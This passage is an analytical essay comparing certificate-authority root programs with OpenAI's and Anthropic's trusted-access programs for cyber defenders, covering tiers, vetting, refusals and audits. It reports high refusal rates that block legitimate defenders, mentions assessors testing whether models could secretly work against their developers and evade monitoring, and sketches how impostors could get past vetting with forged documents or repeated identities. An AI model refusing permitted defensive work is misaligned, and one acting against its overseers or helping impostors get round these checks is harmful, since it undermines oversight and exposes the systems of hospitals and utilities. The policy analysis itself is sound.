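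A vendor has more reason to fear losing users when it wants to reject certificates that websites are already using, which is why Google gave Symantec's customers so long to move. Shorter lifetimes weaken this restraint too, because the faster certificates expire, the less disruption a vendor risks by imposing a rule alone. Google's rule on P-256 keys covers existing certificates and gives CAs 102 days' notice. If those certificates had lasted two years, the rule would have broken a large part of the web. By Hurst's count, Google's own CA issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates, so the rule is hard to explain as favouritism.

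## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide who counts as a cyber defender

An AI model that can find software flaws for a program's owner to fix can also find them for an attacker to exploit. AI developers therefore block many cybersecurity requests from ordinary users but make exceptions for users they accept as cyber defenders.

A request alone rarely shows what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. An AI developer that wants to help only the programmer has to find out who the user is.

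Developers train models to refuse some requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic and stop suspicious requests. A trusted access program relaxes one or both of these blocks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. An ordinary user who asked for code to exploit the flaw was refused. A member of the program got working code, but was refused when asking to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, built a tool for the live attack and used it successfully on a test server.

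### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Individuals could join by proving their identity, and security teams could ask for an invitation to use more permissive models.

On 14 April, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to the program. Eight were large financial firms, such as Citi and Goldman Sachs, and most of the others sold security or network services.

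In August, OpenAI split the program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers' blocks from general models and suited most defenders. Daybreak Red gave access to models trained for work such as penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations.

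The program has since become less useful to individuals. By late November, OpenAI accepted individual applications only for Blue, though a few people had Red access as an exception. Only Red loosens the blocks on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to the original Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, which probably explains the caution.

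### OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally

In its April 2026 announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and said it wanted to rely less on manual decisions.

A charitable reading is that OpenAI was refusing to hand-pick members the way Anthropic had a week earlier. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* reports that the analyst firm Constellation Research took the announcement as a deliberate jab at Anthropic. OpenAI's route for individuals fits the charitable reading fairly well, because an adult with a paid plan, an identity document and a physical security key for logging in can apply without knowing anyone at the company.

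OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an organisation applies by filling in a form, and the identity-checking company Persona then verifies the organisation. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An automated check probably could not measure that last factor. Even an organisation with Red access needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the latest of the specialised models.

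The partner program is even harder to reconcile with the April statement. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* lists sixteen firms, including IBM, PwC and CrowdStrike, that may use the models to test and repair their customers' systems. The customers receive the findings but not the models. This may be the most useful arrangement for a company with no security staff, which could do little with a model itself. Other companies can apply for Daybreak to protect their own systems, but OpenAI chooses which security firms may use the models on customers' behalf.

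Even when screening is automated, OpenAI still decides centrally who qualifies, because it writes the test, chooses the contractor that checks identities, and doesn't let its support staff overrule the result. It has good reason to screen people, since the alternatives are to block everyone or no one. The April statement would have been more accurate if it had promised to decide by published rules where possible.

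### Project Glasswing and its invited partners

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first gave cyber defenders access by invitation. On 7 April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 named launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

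Anthropic's launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which run root programs. They also included Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, all five of which appeared on OpenAI's list nine days later. The two companies described their principles differently, but their first choices overlapped a good deal.

Starting with these organisations made sense because a repair to a major operating system protects everyone who uses it. Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it added about 150 organisations on 2 June, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people, but does not explain how Anthropic reached that number. Anthropic worked on the expansion with existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

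Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Inviting that many one at a time would be impractical.

### When the US government chose

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and its general-purpose version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor.

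On 26 June, the government let Mythos 5 return to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fatimah (2026) pointed out in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies were included. GovConWire, a news site about government contracting, cited a report that the Commerce Department had not published its criteria for choosing them.

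The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign organisations that relied on Mythos 5 were without it for longer than the selected American ones, regardless of what Anthropic thought of them.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Defenders who lost access could fairly ask the government to meet that standard, and ask Anthropic to meet it when it decides whom to admit.

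### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the blocks on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals who applied. On 6 October, it merged the two schemes under the second name and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help article, gives the rules as of 2 December:

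| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
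| Who may not | Users of the free plan | Individuals, and organisations on the small-team plan | The same, and infrastructure operators that need only defensive tools |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |
| US government's part | None stated | None stated | Anthropic reviews every applicant in collaboration with the government |

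Anthropic bans some activities in every tier of access, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs further approval for each service.

Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This is a serious condition for security teams, whose requests may describe weaknesses they have not yet fixed. Organisations that already had an exemption for Mythos or Fable can use the program without data retention for internal work. Anthropic has also promised an option for eligible customers to store the data in cloud systems they control. In October it expected to offer this later in the autumn, but the option was not generally available by 2 December.

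Anthropic does not say whether the American government can veto an applicant for Specialized Access. In October, it said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad, which suggests that officials have some influence over how many are eligible. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its grid with the least restricted settings must therefore accept a review involving the American government.

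Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. A spring invitation therefore brought an added advantage by the autumn, because newcomers to that tier face the longest review.

Anthropic has changed several rules since the launch. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days for all applications. The target is now shorter for Defense Access and longer for Red Team Access, and Specialized Access no longer has one. Anthropic now also accepts applications for some defensive products that members build for their customers, and it has added a newer model, Mythos 5.2. From 15 December, Defense Access members must use phishing-resistant login methods and stop using long-lived access keys.

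In April, Anthropic had the more exclusive program for its strongest model, while OpenAI emphasised verification open to all. This has since partly reversed, because individuals can now apply to use Anthropic's Mythos with fewer blocks, whereas OpenAI's individual tier keeps the ordinary blocks on its newest models.

### What a tier is worth

Anthropic tested the three levels of blocking below Specialized Access on Claude Opus 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports the results. The company used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. The model attempted each challenge five times at each level, which makes 50 trials:

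| Access | Trials in which a safeguard intervened | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No membership | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Since nothing blocked the model under Red Team Access, the 16 failures there presumably reflect the limits of its ability.

These figures come from Anthropic's own test of safeguards that it designed. They are also a poor measure of the everyday value of Defense Access, because that tier is mostly not intended for multistage operations. The share of legitimate malware analysis that the safeguards still block would be more useful to an incident responder. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may refuse members' permitted work, but does not give that share.

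OpenAI published a similar comparison in August, based on an internal test of advanced requests such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. By both companies' figures, the first tier allows very little additional offensive work, so a penetration tester needs the second, which neither company lets individuals apply for.

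Anthropic also measures the program by the flaws members find. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own search of open-source software, from April to October, added another 5,500. Over 33,000 of the flaws have received one of the top two severity ratings, critical or high. CNA reports that the partners' figure comes from surveying a limited number of them, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

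These are also company figures. Even if the count is correct, it does not show how many of the flaws the partners have fixed, or how many they would have found with other tools. Anthropic wrote in June that finding flaws had become easier than verifying, disclosing and patching them.

### Criteria, refusals and removal

Anthropic is fairly specific about the evidence it wants for Red Team Access. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been in business for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates, and supply a client reference or a redacted sample of its work. Outsiders could check most of this, and a small firm can see which requirements it doesn't meet. Anthropic says that meeting these criteria does not guarantee approval.

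Other grounds for refusal leave more to judgement. In October, Anthropic listed factors that could make an organisation ineligible, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version omits this list, so applicants can learn less from it about why Anthropic might refuse them.

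Intelligence agencies have had access to Anthropic's models despite the caution about intelligence work. GovConWire cites a report that parts of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June order. Anthropic may distinguish between an agency it deals with directly and a contractor that could pass the capability on.

A refused applicant has few options. In July, Anthropic's help article *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* included an appeal form and acknowledged that the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. By December, Anthropic's rules no longer mentioned appeals. They allow a new application after seven days, which helps applicants who can find better evidence but not those who think Anthropic misjudged their original evidence.

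An applicant who fails OpenAI's verification may try again if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but the help page does not list them.

OpenAI's individual members can lose access if they switch off the required login protections or no longer have a qualifying security key. To regain it, they must restore the settings and apply again. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company reports on its help pages how many applicants it has refused or how many members it has removed.

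### Who was left out, and who objected

In April, IDM, an Australian technology publication, reported that Glasswing's roughly 50 partners were all based in the United States, with none from Australia or New Zealand. Anthropic's announcement named only the launch partners, so readers could not check the rest of the list. In June, the Financial Times reported that the new group included organisations from both countries, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. Anthropic declined to name the organisations or the countries.

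Secrecy protects members from attackers who want to know who has access and which systems are being examined. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose the organisations that most needed help.

Some individual researchers have complained about OpenAI's checks. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic accepted them at once but OpenAI rejected them repeatedly, even though Persona had confirmed their identity. OpenAI accepted a colleague on the same team. Its support staff replied that the process did "not support retries or appeals". The researcher may have been ineligible for a reason OpenAI did not disclose, or the software may have failed, but nobody outside the company can tell which.

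OpenAI has admitted to an error in its verification process. Because of the error, it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue and asked them to apply again. One user who had been a member for over a month reapplied and was found ineligible, according to another forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. OpenAI may have approved the account wrongly the first time, but the user could not find out because support staff would neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one.

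In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, welcomed Glasswing's expansion but doubted how much it would help organisations with fewer resources, which may struggle to fix the flaws a model finds. Both companies have since offered credits to pay for model use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites requests from nonprofits and infrastructure operators. Even with credits, a small water company may have nobody to install the fixes.

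Ji also asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic should run partnerships that governments and industry have traditionally run together, now that AI companies can "set the terms of the partnerships and invite people in". Anthropic had suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be best suited to run this work. Six months later, it merged Glasswing into a program it runs itself.

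## What carries over from certificate authorities to cyber defenders, and what does not

If Apple refuses a certificate authority (CA), the CA is of little use to most websites, even if Google, Microsoft and Mozilla accept it. A cyber defender refused by OpenAI, however, can still apply to Anthropic, and so can an attacker posing as a defender. This difference, more than any other, determines which of the root programs' practices AI developers could usefully copy. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison of the two systems, so this section draws on the rules and records of each.

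### The two systems side by side

| | Root programs | Trusted access programs |
|---|---|---|
| What a successful applicant gets | The power to vouch for almost any website | Use of a model with fewer blocks, for permitted work |
| Who suffers from a wrong admission | People whose software trusts the CA | Anyone whose systems the member attacks |
| Who suffers from a wrong refusal | Mainly the CA | The defender, and people who rely on the systems it protects |
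| What outsiders can see | Logged certificates, many incident reports, and some applications | The rules, and whatever the developer or a member announces |
| Number of applicants | 29 requests pending at Mozilla in March 2026 | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in OpenAI's April plan |
| Time to a decision | Months or years | Days or weeks |
| Who profits | Mozilla charges no fee; Google and Microsoft also run CAs | Developers sell the use of the models |
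| Role of states | Some run CAs, and some intercept traffic | Many are customers, and the United States helps to vet some applicants |

Microsoft put its customers at risk when it trusted Fina, the Croatian CA that issued certificates for Cloudflare's address. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* counts only about 201 unexpired certificates from Fina, so customers got almost no benefit in return. They could at least have used another browser. But a hospital may never have dealt with the developer of the AI model that helps an attacker break into its systems, and it can't protect itself by choosing a stricter developer.

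How much an impostor gains depends on the tier. By OpenAI's own figures, Daybreak Blue hardly changes how many advanced attack requests a model completes. Anthropic's Red Team Access would be more dangerous for an impostor to have. In Anthropic's test of multistage cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68% of its trials with Red Team Access, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions under Red Team Access, such as deploying ransomware, according to Help Net Security. Otherwise, an impostor would have close to the model's full ability.

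Wrongly refusing a CA does the public little harm. Website owners can get certificates from dozens of other CAs, some of them free, and visitors notice nothing, so a root program can be strict. But an AI developer that wrongly refuses a water company's security team may leave the water supply easier to attack. In August, Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Refused defenders can still use the generally available models, which, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), help with tasks such as code review and finding flaws in the user's own source code.

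AI developers also know more about their members than root programs know about CAs. Anthropic normally keeps members' data so it can look for misuse, whereas a root program sees little of a CA's daily work beyond its certificates and reports. The public, however, can see less of what members do than of what CAs do, because anyone can search the certificate logs but almost nobody outside the developer can see how a member uses a model.

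States also have a different role. Grindal and colleagues conclude from the history of surveillance that governments must be treated as potential adversaries of internet users and of one another. AI developers, by contrast, treat many governments as defenders. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry among the users of its cyber models or tools. NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) in a month.

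### One approval or all of them

Suppose four gatekeepers each mistakenly admit 10% of bad applicants, and their mistakes are independent. The 10% is illustrative, because nobody has published the true rate for either system.

A bad CA that wants to sell certificates needs all four approvals. The chance that it gets them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

An attacker posing as a defender needs only one. Each gatekeeper refuses him with probability 0.9, so the chance that at least one lets him in is

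1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.344, or about 34%.

If the gatekeepers also refuse 10% of good applicants by mistake, a good CA has a 34% chance of being left off at least one list, while a good defender has only a 0.01% chance of being refused by every gatekeeper. Entry is harder for sound newcomers in the certificate system and easier for impostors in the system for cyber defenders.

The calculation overstates the safety of the certificate system in one respect. A CA that wants to deceive people, and doesn't care about selling certificates, needs a place on just one vendor's list, though it can then deceive only the people who use that list.

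Differences in strictness between gatekeepers also matter more for defenders than for CAs. Suppose the four developers wrongly approve an impostor 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% of the time. His chance of getting in somewhere is then 41%. If the strictest developer halves its error rate to 1%, his chance barely changes, but if the laxest halves its rate to 15%, his chance falls to 29%. For CAs, halving any root program's error rate halves the chance that a bad applicant gets onto every list. A single strict vendor can also impose a rule on all CAs, as Apple did with the 398-day limit, but a single strict AI developer cannot do the same for access to cyber capabilities.

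An impostor may also get several tries. If he can return with a new identity each time and has an independent 10% chance of being approved, ten applications to one developer give him a 65% chance of being approved at least once.

If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only gatekeepers, and each independently approved 10% of attackers by mistake, an attacker who applied once to both would have a 19% chance of getting access to at least one company's models. The number of gatekeepers is likely to grow. *Trusted access for cyber*, which OpenAI published when it launched its pilot, predicted that there would soon be many cyber-capable models from different providers, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An open-weight model has no gatekeeper once it is public. OpenAI's refusal therefore protects people only to the extent that its models are better than whatever the attacker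 can get elsewhere.

### When gatekeepers make the same mistakes

Gatekeepers make some of the same mistakes because they examine much of the same evidence. All four root programs, for example, relied on the same audits of eMudhra and missed its very short cryptographic keys. An impostor with a stolen passport, a properly registered company and a forged client reference might likewise deceive every AI developer that asks for those documents.

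The overlap changes the figures a good deal. Suppose each gatekeeper still admits 10 of every 100 bad applicants, but 5 of those 10 have papers that fool all four gatekeepers. Each gatekeeper also admits 5 of the other 95, independently of the other three.

| Mistakes that all four gatekeepers share | Bad applicant passes all four | Bad applicant passes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 34% |
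| Half | 5% | 23% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If half the mistakes are shared, a bad CA is about 500 times as likely to get onto every list as it would be if the mistakes were independent, so four reviews of the same documents provide much less protection than they appear to. The impostor who needs only one approval is somewhat less likely to succeed than before, because if one developer detects him, the others probably will too. He still has a better chance than the CA unless all the mistakes are shared.

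The same percentages apply to wrongful refusals. A good defender's chance of being refused by every developer rises from 0.01% to 5% if half the mistakes are shared. Wrongful refusals are most likely to fall on defenders who lack the evidence that every developer wants, such as a new firm with no accreditation or a researcher who has never published a finding. Governments can also make every developer refuse the same defenders. The American order of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's models, but a similar order to every American developer would have cut foreign defenders off from all of those developers' models.

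Other mistakes clearly aren't shared between developers. Anthropic immediately accepted the researcher whom OpenAI kept refusing, so having a second developer to turn to worked as an appeal.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the impostor's advantage by telling each other whom they had removed for misuse. An attacker expelled by one company could then not simply move to the other, but neither could a defender expelled by mistake. A shared list would therefore need a way to correct mistakes, which neither company seems to have for its own decisions.

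### Who gains from a refusal

Grindal and colleagues argue that browser vendors gain nothing from arbitrary exclusions because vendors earn money indirectly, from the users and traffic their browsers attract. A careless CA reduces people's confidence in the whole web, which hurts every vendor, while an arbitrary refusal brings in no revenue. Grindal and colleagues also observe that vendors do not appear to auction places on their lists, although a place is worth money and raises a CA's sale price.

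The argument is fairly good for Mozilla but weaker for vendors that also issue certificates. By Unmitigated Risk's count, Google's CA accounted for 8.88% of unexpired precertificates and Microsoft's for 3.45%.

It does not fit AI developers at all, because they sell the access they restrict. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, and Anthropic excludes users of its free plan. Both companies therefore have a reason to admit people, so choosing the wrong people is a greater danger than refusing everyone.

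A developer that considers only its own finances will admit an applicant if the expected revenue exceeds the chance of misuse multiplied by what a scandal would cost the company. The public would want it to compare the applicant's value as a defender with the chance of misuse multiplied by the harm to everyone. For example, a small water company might pay $2,000 a year and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing the model and causing a scandal that costs the developer $10 million. The developer's expected cost is $10,000, so it refuses. But if access prevents an average of $100,000 of damage a year and misuse would do $50 million of harm, admitting the company would leave the public $50,000 better off on average. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer may neglect small defenders. It may also wrongly admit a large customer whose fees outweigh the developer's share of the risk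 but not the public's.

Developers may also compete with applicants. OpenAI sells a tool that continuously scans code and prepares patches, similar to what some security firms sell. OpenAI also chooses which firms may use its models on customers' systems, so it could hold back a rival. There is no sign that it has done so, but an outsider would struggle to find out.

In reply, the developers can make a strong case that a company that earns money from each member has every reason to let honest defenders in. It also has good reason to fear impostors, because a serious attack with its model could bring lawsuits and government orders. OpenAI tells customers that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access. It also plans to automate its checks, and a check that looks only at identity and intended use cannot favour whoever pays most.

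Both companies also offer some help for free. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects regular scans by its strongest models. By April, OpenAI had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and said that its security tool had contributed to fixing over 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. Finally, a developer that monitors its members can cut one off as soon as it notices misuse. A defender refused by one developer may also find another, whereas a CA that Chrome refuses has no comparable alternative.

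This reply answers the charge that developers gain from shutting out defenders in general, but it is less convincing when those shut out are small organisations or commercial rivals. A free scan gives a project findings, but the developer still controls the tool. Cutting off an attacker does not undo an attack that has already succeeded. Most of the reply also depends on facts that only the developers can check, such as how often they refuse good applicants.

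### Which practices would transfer

Published criteria carry over easily. A developer can write one set of rules for any number of applicants and apply them in days, without revealing anything about unfixed flaws. Anthropic already does much of this for Red Team Access. Giving reasons for refusal would go beyond the precedent, because neither Mozilla nor Google promises to explain its decisions.

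Many reasons for rejecting an applicant would give an attacker little help. OpenAI could tell applicants that their region isn't eligible, their identity check failed, or their work belongs in another tier. Developers can object that explanations would teach impostors to do better, since someone who learns that a client reference looked false will forge a better one. But OpenAI could keep its methods of detecting fraud secret and still give most honest applicants something to correct.

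Discussing each cyber defender's application in public would take too long. The CCADB rules allow three discussions at a time, each lasting six weeks, or about 26 a year. At that rate, 1,000 applicants would take about 38 years. Publishing the names would also give attackers a list of people whose accounts are worth stealing. Mozilla says it marks rejected requests as denied in its public tracker, but if a software error led to a similar mark against a freelance researcher, it could damage their reputation.

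Public discussion might still work for the few security firms that OpenAI lets use its models on other companies' systems. OpenAI has already named sixteen of them, so secrecy is no obstacle, and their customers may know things about them that OpenAI does not. AI developers could also invite comments on proposed rules before adopting them, as Google does with CAs. Anthropic changed several eligibility rules between October and December, and comments from affected defenders might have revealed problems in advance.

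A live public record of what members do with the models would be dangerous. Certificate Transparency works because certificates are meant for public use and a bank can recognise a false one, but a defender's requests may describe an unfixed flaw in a hospital's network. Anthropic and its partners reported about 134,500 verified flaws, while Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches. The gap suggests that a public record would have exposed many systems that were still vulnerable, though the two figures don't give a repair rate, because one patch can fix several flaws and companies may not report every fix.

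Developers could publish some of this information later. Security researchers commonly wait until a fix is available before they describe a flaw, and some of Daybreak's government users have done the same. CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. It reported them to MikroTik, which released fixes. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, also reported on using several developers' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed.

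OpenAI selected these examples, and voluntary disclosure is weak because it shows members' successes but does not reveal impostors, who publish nothing. The delay could also be long because, as Ji told IT Brew, operators of critical infrastructure struggle to fix flaws.

A developer could, however, keep its records secret and still let an auditor check them later. It would put a hash of each access decision, and of each member's activity, into an append-only tree like the ones certificate logs use, and publish only the top hash. Each record would include a random number so that outsiders could not confirm a guess at its contents by hashing it. After an incident, the developer would show the relevant records to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had altered them. The tree would not prove that the developer had recorded everything. An honest member could ask for a receipt and complain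 if its entry was missing, but an impostor would prefer to have no entry.

### Audits, statistics and appeals

Aggregate statistics would reveal much less about individual members. A developer could publish how many people and organisations applied to each tier, how many it refused and for what types of reason, how long decisions took, and how many members it later removed. It could divide the totals by region and organisation size, which would show whether small defenders were doing worse than large ones. If a tier had only a few members in a country, the developer could combine figures for several countries to avoid identifying those members.

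Totals are hard to interpret when the organisations contributing to them use different definitions. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's figure for flaws found by its partners comes from 33 reports, and the organisations classified their findings in different ways. Statistics on refusals would have the same problem if some companies counted abandoned applications as refusals and others did not. The statistics also can't show which refusals were mistakes.

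An independent auditor could measure a developer's mistakes directly by submitting test applications, some from qualified defenders to measure wrongful refusals and some from invented impostors to measure wrongful approvals. If the developer rejected 100 out of 100 impostors, its true rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate it would reject 100 in a row about 5% of the time. This is a much better test than reading the developer's procedures, though it covers only the kinds of deception the auditor thought to try.

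OpenAI has recently given outside assessors a place inside the company, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks include checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this. None of the tasks the article describes concerns who gets access to cyber models, but OpenAI could add one that does.

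The arrangement also shows how a company can limit the people who examine it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. An auditor of access decisions would need to read the application files, talk to the reviewers, and be free to publish its findings.

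Auditing would also need somebody to act on the findings. If a CA fails an audit, a root program can remove it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent gatekeeper, so a critical audit could influence them only through publicity, customers or the government.

An audit also does not help the individual applicant. The user who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's error and failed the new check may have been ineligible, but only someone with access to the file could tell.

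An outside appeal panel could look at that file in confidence. If a developer refused 2,000 applicants in a year and a tenth of them appealed, the panel would have a manageable load of about four cases a week. It could ask the developer to reconsider, explain the result to the applicant as far as security allowed, and publish how often it had found a mistake. It could not overrule a government order, and impostors would appeal too, so the developer might keep the final decision. The panel would still be more independent than Mozilla's process, in which appeals go to another committee within the same organisation. Hearing appeals would be a modest first task for the kind of independent body Anthropic suggested in April.
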